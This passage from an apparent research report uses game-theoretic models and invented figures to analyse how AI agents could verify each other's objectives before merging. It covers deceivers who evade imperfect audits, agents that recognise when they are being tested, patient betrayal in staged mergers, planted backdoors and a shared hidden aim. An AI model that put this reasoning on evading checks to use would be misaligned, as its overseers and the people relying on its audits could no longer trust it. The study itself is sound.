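Heller and Mohlin define the effective cost of deception as the smallest value of k/q across the higher levels, where k is the cost of reaching a level and q is the probability that a player at that level deceives one at the lowest level. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is stable if a player's gain from defecting against a cooperator is no greater than this effective cost.

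With the payoffs used earlier, a player gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator. Suppose the second level costs 0.3 and no higher level has a lower effective cost. If players at the second level deceive those at the first 20 per cent of the time, the effective cost is 1.5, which exceeds the gain from defecting, so cooperation is stable. If they succeed 50 per cent of the time, the effective cost is only 0.6. Deceivers then gain 0.5 on average at a cost of 0.3, so they spread and no stable state exists. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that such a population would cycle endlessly between naive cooperation and periods of deception.

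In the stable state, everyone stays at the lowest level of sophistication, because more brings no benefit when all players cooperate. An arms race between liars and detectors occurs only while the population is out of equilibrium. This somewhat supports the view that agents can escape the race, but only if deception takes a lot of resources relative to the advantage it gives. If AI progress let agents gain a small lead in deception with few resources, the model predicts the opposite.

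The model also assumes that equals can read each other perfectly, which is much of what two merging agents are trying to achieve. Heller and Mohlin relaxed this assumption by letting each player see the other's type only with probability p when there was no deception. For any p below 1, the Prisoner's Dilemma had no stable state, however costly deception was. The model also describes a population of players who meet repeatedly, which is quite different from two agents merging once.

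However, they found that an outcome is stable at any p if it gives the players the largest possible total and neither can gain by departing from it alone. Dai's safeguard gives the handover both properties. With the safeguard, a delegate that withholds its resources gets 0.3 instead of 0.6 or 0.85, so it gains nothing by defecting, and its counterpart can know this without reading its preferences. The result suggests that changing the rules of the handover could help the agents more than better inspection. It doesn't extend to the reports of U1 and U2 before the handover, where an agent can still gain by lying.

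Another reply to Ngo's claim is that the checker chooses the test. One forum participant compared verification to an airport checkpoint, which a traveller can get through by hiding contraband very cleverly or by not carrying any. The guards only have to make smuggling hard enough that it isn't worth attempting, and they can do that without being cleverer than the traveller. Likewise, an agent could refuse to merge unless its counterpart supplies a small program with a proof or accepts a simple escrow.

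A critic of the comparison with airport security answered that guards know roughly what they are looking for, while an agent inspecting an unfamiliar mind does not. The critic added that a traveller who is caught goes to jail, and that an agent that wrongly approves a merger might lose everything, which rarely happens to a guard who misses a bag.

Tests of behaviour may become less reliable as agents improve, because a more capable agent can more easily recognise when it is being tested. Proofs don't have this weakness, since a reliable checker rejects an invalid proof however capable the agent that wrote it. More capable agents should therefore be able to prove more about the systems they build, but learning what they want by questioning them should remain just as hard.

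The gap in capability between the agents may matter more than how capable they are overall. In Heller and Mohlin's model, players can deceive only less capable players, and Leskelä likewise expects uneven abilities to leave room for concealment. If the trust's delegate is far more capable, it may be able to hide something from the cooperative's delegate during construction, even on neutral ground. The cooperative's delegate could insist on a successor simple enough for it to understand. The trust's delegate would then have to decide whether the merger was still worthwhile if the successor would be less capable than itself.

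## At what price does verification stop a merger?

Joint construction and legible designs can lower the cost of verification but not eliminate it. If the cost is still too high, the agents can merge without checking, which is a reasonable gamble if betrayal is unlikely enough. Verification cost stops a merger only when merging unchecked is a bad gamble and the check costs more than the merger is likely to bring.

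### The most a check is worth

This section uses a model invented for this report, with made-up figures. Agent B is considering merging with agent A. Compared with staying separate, B gains G if A is honest and loses L if A is a deceiver. B estimates the probability that A is a deceiver as q. B can pay C for a perfect check, which exposes every deceiver and never accuses an honest agent.

| B's choice | Expected gain |
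|---|---|
| Stay separate | 0 |
| Merge without checking | (1 − q)G − qL |
| Check, and merge only if A is honest | (1 − q)G − C |

Checking is better than merging unchecked if C is below qL, the average loss that the check prevents, and better than staying separate if C is below (1 − q)G, the average gain from honest partners. B should therefore check only if C is below the smaller of these two amounts. Cost alone blocks the merger only if merging unchecked would lose on average (qL exceeds (1 − q)G) and C also exceeds (1 − q)G.

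Suppose that an honest merger would bring B 10 and a betrayal would cost it 40.

| Chance of deceit | Gain from merging unchecked | Most B should pay for a check | If the check costs more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5 | 2 | B merges unchecked |
| 10% | 5 | 4 | B merges unchecked |
| 20% | 0 | 8 | B is indifferent |
| 30% | −5 | 7 | B stays separate |
| 50% | −15 | 5 | B stays separate |
| 90% | −35 | 1 | B stays separate |

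If B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that A is a deceiver, it merges whatever the check costs. At 30 per cent, it buys a check that costs up to 7 and otherwise walks away. The check is worth most at 20 per cent, where B would otherwise be indifferent between merging and walking away. There it is worth GL/(G + L), or 8, so B should never pay more than 8. If B is almost certain that A is a deceiver, the check is worth little because it would probably confirm that B should stay away.

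These limits grow with the agents' resources. If G and L were both a hundred times larger, B could pay up to 700 at a 30 per cent chance of deceit. Controlling more money doesn't make a network harder to read, so verification cost should block small mergers before large ones. The advantage of size is probably smaller than this suggests, though, because a rival with more to win will put more effort into deceiving B.

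Errors in the check can matter more than its price. If the check misses half of all deceivers, the limit at 30 per cent falls from 7 to 1, because B still expects to lose 0.3 × 0.5 × 40 = 6 to deceivers who pass. B would do better to pay 5 for a perfect check than to get this one free. If the check also rejects one honest agent in ten, the limit falls to 0.3.

A check that catches less than about 42 per cent of deceivers is useless to B at these odds, even if it is free. The best set of tools in AuditBench found the hidden behaviour 58 per cent of the time, which would justify a price of just under 2. The average detection rate on the hardest models was 22 per cent, which would not justify merging at any price. A second test that caught half of the deceivers missed by the first would raise the limit for both tests together from 1 to 4, but only if the two tests failed for different reasons.

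### When deceivers respond to checks

The chance of deceit may depend on how often agents check. Nobody would try to deceive B if it always checked, so the checks would be wasted, but other agents would gain from deceiving it if it never did. Game theorists call this an inspection game, and its stable outcome is usually for B to check only some of the time.

B will sometimes check and sometimes not only if both choices are equally good. Merging unchecked loses an average of qL to deceivers, while checking costs C, so the two are equal when

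q = C/L

If a perfect check costs 2 and a betrayal costs 40, the rate of deceit settles at 5 per cent. B then expects to gain 7.5 from the merger, whether or not it checks.

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) analyse an example in which Alice is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If Bobble is honest, Alice and Bobble make a $50,000 profit and split it evenly. If Bobble has told the AI to cheat, Bobble takes all $150,000. Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn what it will do.

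Without simulation, Alice walks away because she expects Bobble to cheat, so neither gains anything. With simulation, there is an equilibrium in which Bobble cheats 7 per cent of the time. Alice simulates the AI five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking. On average, she gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

Making simulation cheaper would reduce how often Bobble cheats, but it would not lead Alice to check more often. How often she checks depends on Bobble's temptation to cheat. Bobble gets $25,000 by being honest and $150,000 by cheating when Alice hasn't checked, so she can skip one check in six before cheating becomes worthwhile. As the price of simulation rises, Bobble cheats more often, until at $20,000 it cheats a fifth of the time and Alice gains nothing by hiring it. The same calculation gives B a limit of 8.

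But cheap checks do not guarantee this outcome. In another equilibrium, Bobble nearly always cheats and Alice walks away without checking. If she expects Bobble to cheat at least 72 per cent of the time, even a $7,000 simulation isn't worth buying, because it would find an honest AI too rarely. This equilibrium disappears if somebody pays Alice slightly more than the simulation costs, because she then always simulates and Bobble does best by being honest. An agent that wants to merge could achieve this by paying for its own inspection. Bobble could easily afford to, since it gains $25,000 from an honest deal.

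The example assumes that the simulation is perfectly reliable and that the AI can't react to being in one. An unreliable check may deter no one. In the earlier case where betrayal would win A the whole resource, B had to catch more than 62.5 per cent of betrayals to make them unprofitable, so an audit that caught 58 per cent would not be enough even if B ran it every time. Also, no check can deter an agent that reports its objective sincerely but has misread its own learned weights.

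### Which agents prosper

Over time, checks may also affect what kinds of agents exist. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987), the economist Robert Frank pointed out that a person who blushes when lying may suffer for it at the time, but will do well in situations that require trust if others know about the blush. In his model, people acquire tastes that help them commit to actions that will later look unattractive. An AI agent whose objectives are easy to check would have a similar advantage in finding a merger partner.

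This does not necessarily eliminate liars. *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, Living Economics' summary of Frank's work, explains that the high returns from consistent honesty also create opportunities for people who exploit it.

Looking for the blush takes effort, so people may stop doing it. Güth, Kliemt and Peleg (2000) model what happens next in *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust*. A first player decides whether to trust a second. If the first player doesn't, each gets s. If the first player does, a trustworthy second player ensures that each gets r, which is larger than s, while an untrustworthy one takes 1 and leaves the first with nothing. Some players can recognise trustworthy partners, but this ability reduces their payoff by C in every encounter. Types of player that earn higher payoffs become more common.

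The players who can recognise others die out if

2C > (s/r)(r − s)

This is the same limit as in B's decision. A first player gains G = r − s by trusting an honest partner and loses L = s by trusting a dishonest one, so the right-hand side is GL/(G + L). The 2 appears because players incur C every time but move first only half the time. If s is 0.4 and r is 0.8, detectors disappear once C exceeds 0.1. Untrustworthy players then outcompete trustworthy ones until first players stop trusting anyone.

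If C is only 0.05, the model has a balance point at which three quarters of the population are trustworthy and one third are detectors. But the population circles this point without settling on it. When most players are trustworthy, detection isn't worth its cost, so detectors decline. Untrustworthy players then multiply, which makes detection worthwhile again. For AI agents, this would mean a long run of honest mergers is weak evidence that checks are unnecessary, because such a run may lead agents to stop checking.

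Güth and colleagues also consider imperfect detection. If the signal is right three times in four for both kinds of player, the highest cost at which detectors can survive is half what it is with perfect detection, but the cycles remain.

### Choosing between several partners

An agent with several possible partners can save money by checking only some of them. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) models a decision-maker with one item to give away, such as a research grant. Every candidate wants the item and knows how much the decision-maker would gain from choosing them. The decision-maker can check any candidate's claim perfectly at a cost but can't use payments to encourage honesty.

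Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that the best rule uses one favoured candidate and a threshold. The decision-maker calculates each candidate's net claim, which is the value the candidate claims minus the cost of checking that claim. If every candidate except the favoured one has a net claim below the threshold, the favoured one gets the item without a check. Otherwise, the decision-maker checks the candidate with the highest net claim, who gets the item if the claim is true.

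Suppose the cooperative's delegate must choose between three partners, X, Y and Z. It favours X and has set the threshold at 5. Y claims to be worth 9 and costs 2 to check, so its net claim is 7. If this is the highest net claim, the delegate checks Y. If Y had claimed only 6, its net claim would have been 4, and the delegate would have accepted X unchecked as long as Z's net claim was also below 5.

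One counterintuitive consequence is that a candidate is more likely to be the favoured one if it is expensive to check, because favouring it lets the decision-maker avoid that expense. If this carried over to mergers, the agent whose objectives were hardest to check might be the one that others accepted without checking.

The finding that an expensive check can count in a candidate's favor carries over to claims about how much a partner would contribute, but not to the danger of betrayal. In the basic model, giving the item to any candidate is at least as good as giving it to nobody, whereas an unchecked merger partner might take everything. Ben-Porath and colleagues say their results extend to a decision-maker who sometimes prefers to keep the item. For an agent worried about betrayal, staying separate would be the natural default, and an expensive check would then count against a candidate.

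### What being inspected costs

The price C covers only the effort of checking. Inspection may also reveal an agent's secrets that have nothing to do with its honesty. Kovařík and colleagues give an example in which one player invites another to join a startup that would earn each 100. The second player would keep its profit in an account with a four-letter password. The first player would never try to guess the password, because there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess leads to jail. But if the first player can cheaply simulate the second, it can learn the password and steal the money. The second player foresees this and turns down the project, so cheap inspection leaves both worse off.

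An AI agent's secrets might include the point at which it gives in to threats. It would like rivals to believe that it never gives in, even if it would when the stakes were high enough. A rival that found this point in the agent's learned weights could make a threat just large enough to work.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), exposure of this kind explains why states seldom agree to limit their weapons, although an arms race wastes resources on both sides. Coe and Vaynman treat the inspections themselves as free, since paying inspectors costs very little compared with arming or fighting. A deal must still meet two requirements:

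- Inspections must be likely enough to catch cheating that the inspected state won't attempt it.
- Inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal.

No deal is possible if every inspection thorough enough to meet the first requirement would violate the second. In the model, the states can always reach a deal when inspections reveal nothing of military value, however tempting cheating would be.

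The two requirements also apply to the agents dividing one unit of a resource, each of which gets 0.2 alone and 0.5 from a merger. B needs to catch more than 62.5 per cent of betrayals. Suppose an inspection that catches a fraction p of betrayals also reveals enough of A's weaknesses for B to get 0.2 + 0.4p by attacking. B prefers merging to attacking if p is below 75 per cent, so an inspection that catches 70 per cent meets both requirements. If B could get 0.2 + 0.6p, it would prefer attacking once p passed 50 per cent, and no inspection would be both reliable enough for B and safe enough for A.

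Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict in several historical cases. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 and had no weapons of mass destruction by 2003, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. This left other countries suspicious and contributed to the war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not rely on limits to German arms without inspections. The most successful agreements of that period covered large warships, which states could count by spying on one another. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help.

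Earlier scholars put more of the blame for failed arms control on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home can block a treaty mainly because the other side refuses inspections intrusive enough to satisfy them. They estimate that the arms races they examined account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, but fear of inspection didn't necessarily cause all of that arming.

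The conflict between verification and secrecy is worse when inspecting one thing could expose other secrets. Inspectors can verify a ban on producing nuclear material at a few large plants, but to verify a ban on turning that material into weapons, they might have to visit many military bases. Learned weights seem to be an extreme version of the second case, because one file holds an agent's objective along with its plans, bargaining limits and vulnerabilities.

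Better tools could ease this problem or make it worse. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that technologies such as AI and small satellites don't always make arms control easier, since information that proves compliance can also give the other side a military advantage. An interpretability tool that could answer one narrow question about an objective would help two merging agents, but an agent would have more reason to refuse inspection if the tool extracted all the information in its network.

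A could limit what it reveals by using homomorphic encryption, which lets B run a test on A's encrypted code without decrypting it. B receives an encrypted answer and must ask A to decrypt it, so A can make sure that B gets only a yes or a no. But A can't tell what B's test checks, and B could use its one answer to find out whether A would give in to a particular threat. To prevent this, the agents would have to agree on the test and run it somewhere they both trusted. Computing on encrypted data is also far slower than ordinary computing, which is a serious obstacle with a large network.

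States remain rivals after an inspection, but an agent that completes an honest merger has no separate weaknesses left to exploit, so exposure hurts it mainly if the merger falls through. Suppose that an honest A would gain 10 from merging, that one inspection in five ends without a merger, and that A then loses 15 because of what B has learned. A's expected gain of 8 exceeds its expected loss of 3, so it should agree to the inspection. If A would lose 50 instead of 15, its expected loss would be 10 and it should refuse, but B may then mistake it for a deceiver.

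Secrets also affect the terms of a merger. In the river valley, the cooperative's delegate gets 0.6 from an equal-shares merger and expects 0.3 in court. If the inspection revealed a flaw in the trust's legal case that raised its expected payoff in court to 0.7, the delegate would demand better terms or go to court. The states Fearon describes hide military advantages for a similar reason.

Inspection can also leave the inspector worse off. Kovařík and colleagues describe a game in which, without inspection, the first player gets 2 and the second gets 1. If the first player can read the second's choice in advance, the second can commit to a different action. The first player's best reply then leaves the first player with only 1 and the second with 2. An agent exploits inspection in this way when it rewrites itself to demand unfair terms.

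### Checking billions of delegates

The number of checks matters too. If each of 8 billion people had a delegate, the delegates could form

8 billion × (8 billion − 1) ÷ 2 ≈ 3.2 × 10^19

pairs. If checking a pair took one second on one computer, a billion computers would need about a thousand years to check them all. If every delegate instead went through one trusted hub, such as the arbitrator that Leskelä describes, 8 billion checks would be enough. The same computers could finish those in eight seconds.

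Even without a hub, delegates that only want to merge could avoid checking every pair by merging two at a time, then merging the results two at a time, until one agent was left. This would take 33 rounds and just under 8 billion mergers, with two checks per merger. The huge number of pairwise checks applies when every delegate must be ready to deal directly with every other.

A hub saves so much work that the main difficulty becomes whether the hub itself can be trusted. Every delegate would have to rely on it and entrust it with secrets, so an attacker would gain far more by corrupting it than by deceiving a single partner. The delegates could pool their resources to examine the hub very thoroughly. If each contributed the resources needed for one check, the examination could use 8 billion times that amount.

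If one delegate in a thousand were a deceiver that passed its check, a merger of everyone would also include 8 million deceivers. Those who had lied only about their own utility functions would do little harm, because each would have a tiny share in the successor's objective, but one who had planted a working backdoor could take everything. A very large merger therefore needs an extremely reliable check on what each member contributes to the successor's code or training, but can tolerate mistakes about what most members want.

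### Trading or merging in part

Agents that stay separate can still cooperate by trading or signing treaties. These agreements also require checks, but of conduct rather than objectives. A grain buyer can weigh a delivery without knowing what the farmer ultimately wants. Coe and Vaynman argue that in arms control, too, it doesn't matter whether the other side secretly hopes to overturn the existing order if monitoring would expose cheating immediately. Checks of conduct have to continue for as long as the agreement does, but either side can withdraw if the other cheats.

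The possibility of trade makes merging harder to justify. Suppose B could instead gain 10 by trading with A, before subtracting the cost of negotiating and checking 100 deals at 0.04 each. Trade then brings B 6, whatever A's real objective is. B should now merge without verifying A's objective only if the chance of deceit is below 8 per cent, down from 20.

| Chance of deceit | Most B should pay for a check, without trade | Most B should pay for a check, with trade |
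|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 (otherwise merges unchecked) | 3.6 (otherwise trades) |
| 30% | 7 (otherwise stays separate) | 2.8 (otherwise trades) |

When B can trade instead of merging, the cost of verification can stop the merger at 10 per cent, which it couldn't do before. But B loses much less if the merger is stopped, because it still gets 6 from trade. Merging keeps its full advantage when trade works badly, for example when the parties can't enforce a contract or when one of them would soon be strong enough to ignore it.

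The agents could also merge in stages. If B hands over its resources in ten equal parts and a deceiver cheats at once, B loses 4 and stops. Even with no check and a 30 per cent chance of deceit, B then expects to gain 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 4 = 5.8. But a patient deceiver would behave well until the last part arrived and then take all 40, which brings B's expected result back to −5. Staging therefore protects B only if A can't reach the parts already transferred, perhaps because a simple escrow program holds them. B may also become too weak to defend itself long before the last stage.

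Collateral is another way to discourage deceit. A could deposit something valuable with a neutral party and lose it if anyone later discovered a betrayal. Suppose A would gain 10 from an honest merger, but 40 from a betrayal that cost B the same amount. The deposit must then be worth more than 30 if discovery is certain, and more than 60 if it happens half the time. If A, like B, has only 40, it can't provide 60. Even a deposit just over 30 would keep most of A's resources out of the merger. The neutral party would also have to detect the betrayal without B's help, because B would no longer exist to report it.

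A deposit resembles what CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls a reducible cost, which the sender of a signal bears up front but can recover depending on its later behaviour. CSET's examples for governments and companies include investing in more interpretable AI models. An AI agent that redesigned itself to be legible would likewise bear the cost first and recover it through later mergers.

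When penalties are too small to stop all lying, an agent with many possible partners should be wary of choosing the one that promises most. In *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017) study candidates who compete for a prize, where the winner faces a limited penalty for a false claim. With many candidates, the best rule shortlists everyone above a threshold and some of those below it, then picks the winner at random from that list. A candidate above the threshold therefore gains nothing by exaggerating.

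Agents could also merge only some of their resources. Pooling a tenth of them doesn't help much if the gain and the possible loss both shrink to a tenth, because the check may cost as much as before. At a 30 per cent chance of deceit, the most B should pay for the check falls from 7 to 0.7.

Partial mergers work better when a few assets account for much of the gain. Suppose the two delegates in the river valley pool only their pumps, and the cooperative's delegate gains 4 if the other is honest and loses 4 if it is deceitful. At a 30 per cent chance of deceit, the cooperative's delegate expects to gain 1.6 without any check. The successor also needs to know only how each side values different water levels, which is much less to verify than a whole objective.

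A successful partial merger can make a full one less attractive. Once the delegates have pooled the pumps, the rest of the merger would bring the cooperative's delegate only 6 and put 36 at risk. It should merge without verification only if the chance of deceit is below about 14 per cent. Sharing the pumps might have given it enough evidence to believe the chance is that low, but a deceiver would also have had good reason to manage the pumps honestly.

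### Agents with a common origin

If two agents have identical learned weights, instructions and memories, and act for the same person, they probably have the same objective and no conflict to settle. Each needs only evidence that the other is a copy, so neither has to interpret the other's weights. Comparing their files, as in Tennenholtz's exact-match program, would show that the files match, and attestation could confirm that the agents are running those files.

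Sharing only the learned weights is much less informative, because each agent's objective also depends on its instructions. Even identical instructions could put the two delegates in the river valley in conflict, for example if each is told to get as much land as possible for its own client.

Common lineage does make some dangers less likely. If both delegates use a widely tested model and can prove that nobody has modified it, neither has much reason to suspect a backdoor in the other's network. They can concentrate on checking instructions, memories and tools, which are easier to read. Suppose this lowers the chance of deceit from 30 per cent to 10 per cent. B would then merge without a check if its only alternative were isolation, but it would still prefer trade worth 6 to an unchecked merger.

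Different versions of a developer's model are a harder case, since further training can change an objective. Paulson's doubt that similar training produces similar aims applies to them too. METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents under test had cooperated with one another at scale, but these agents did not merge, so the finding is weak evidence about whether they would have given up their resources to a common successor.

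Copies can also share a flaw. If the model behind both delegates has a hidden aim that neither client intended, each delegate could correctly conclude that the other would not threaten it. The two could then merge without any check, and both clients would lose. So the cooperative and the trust would still need an audit, even when their delegates did not.
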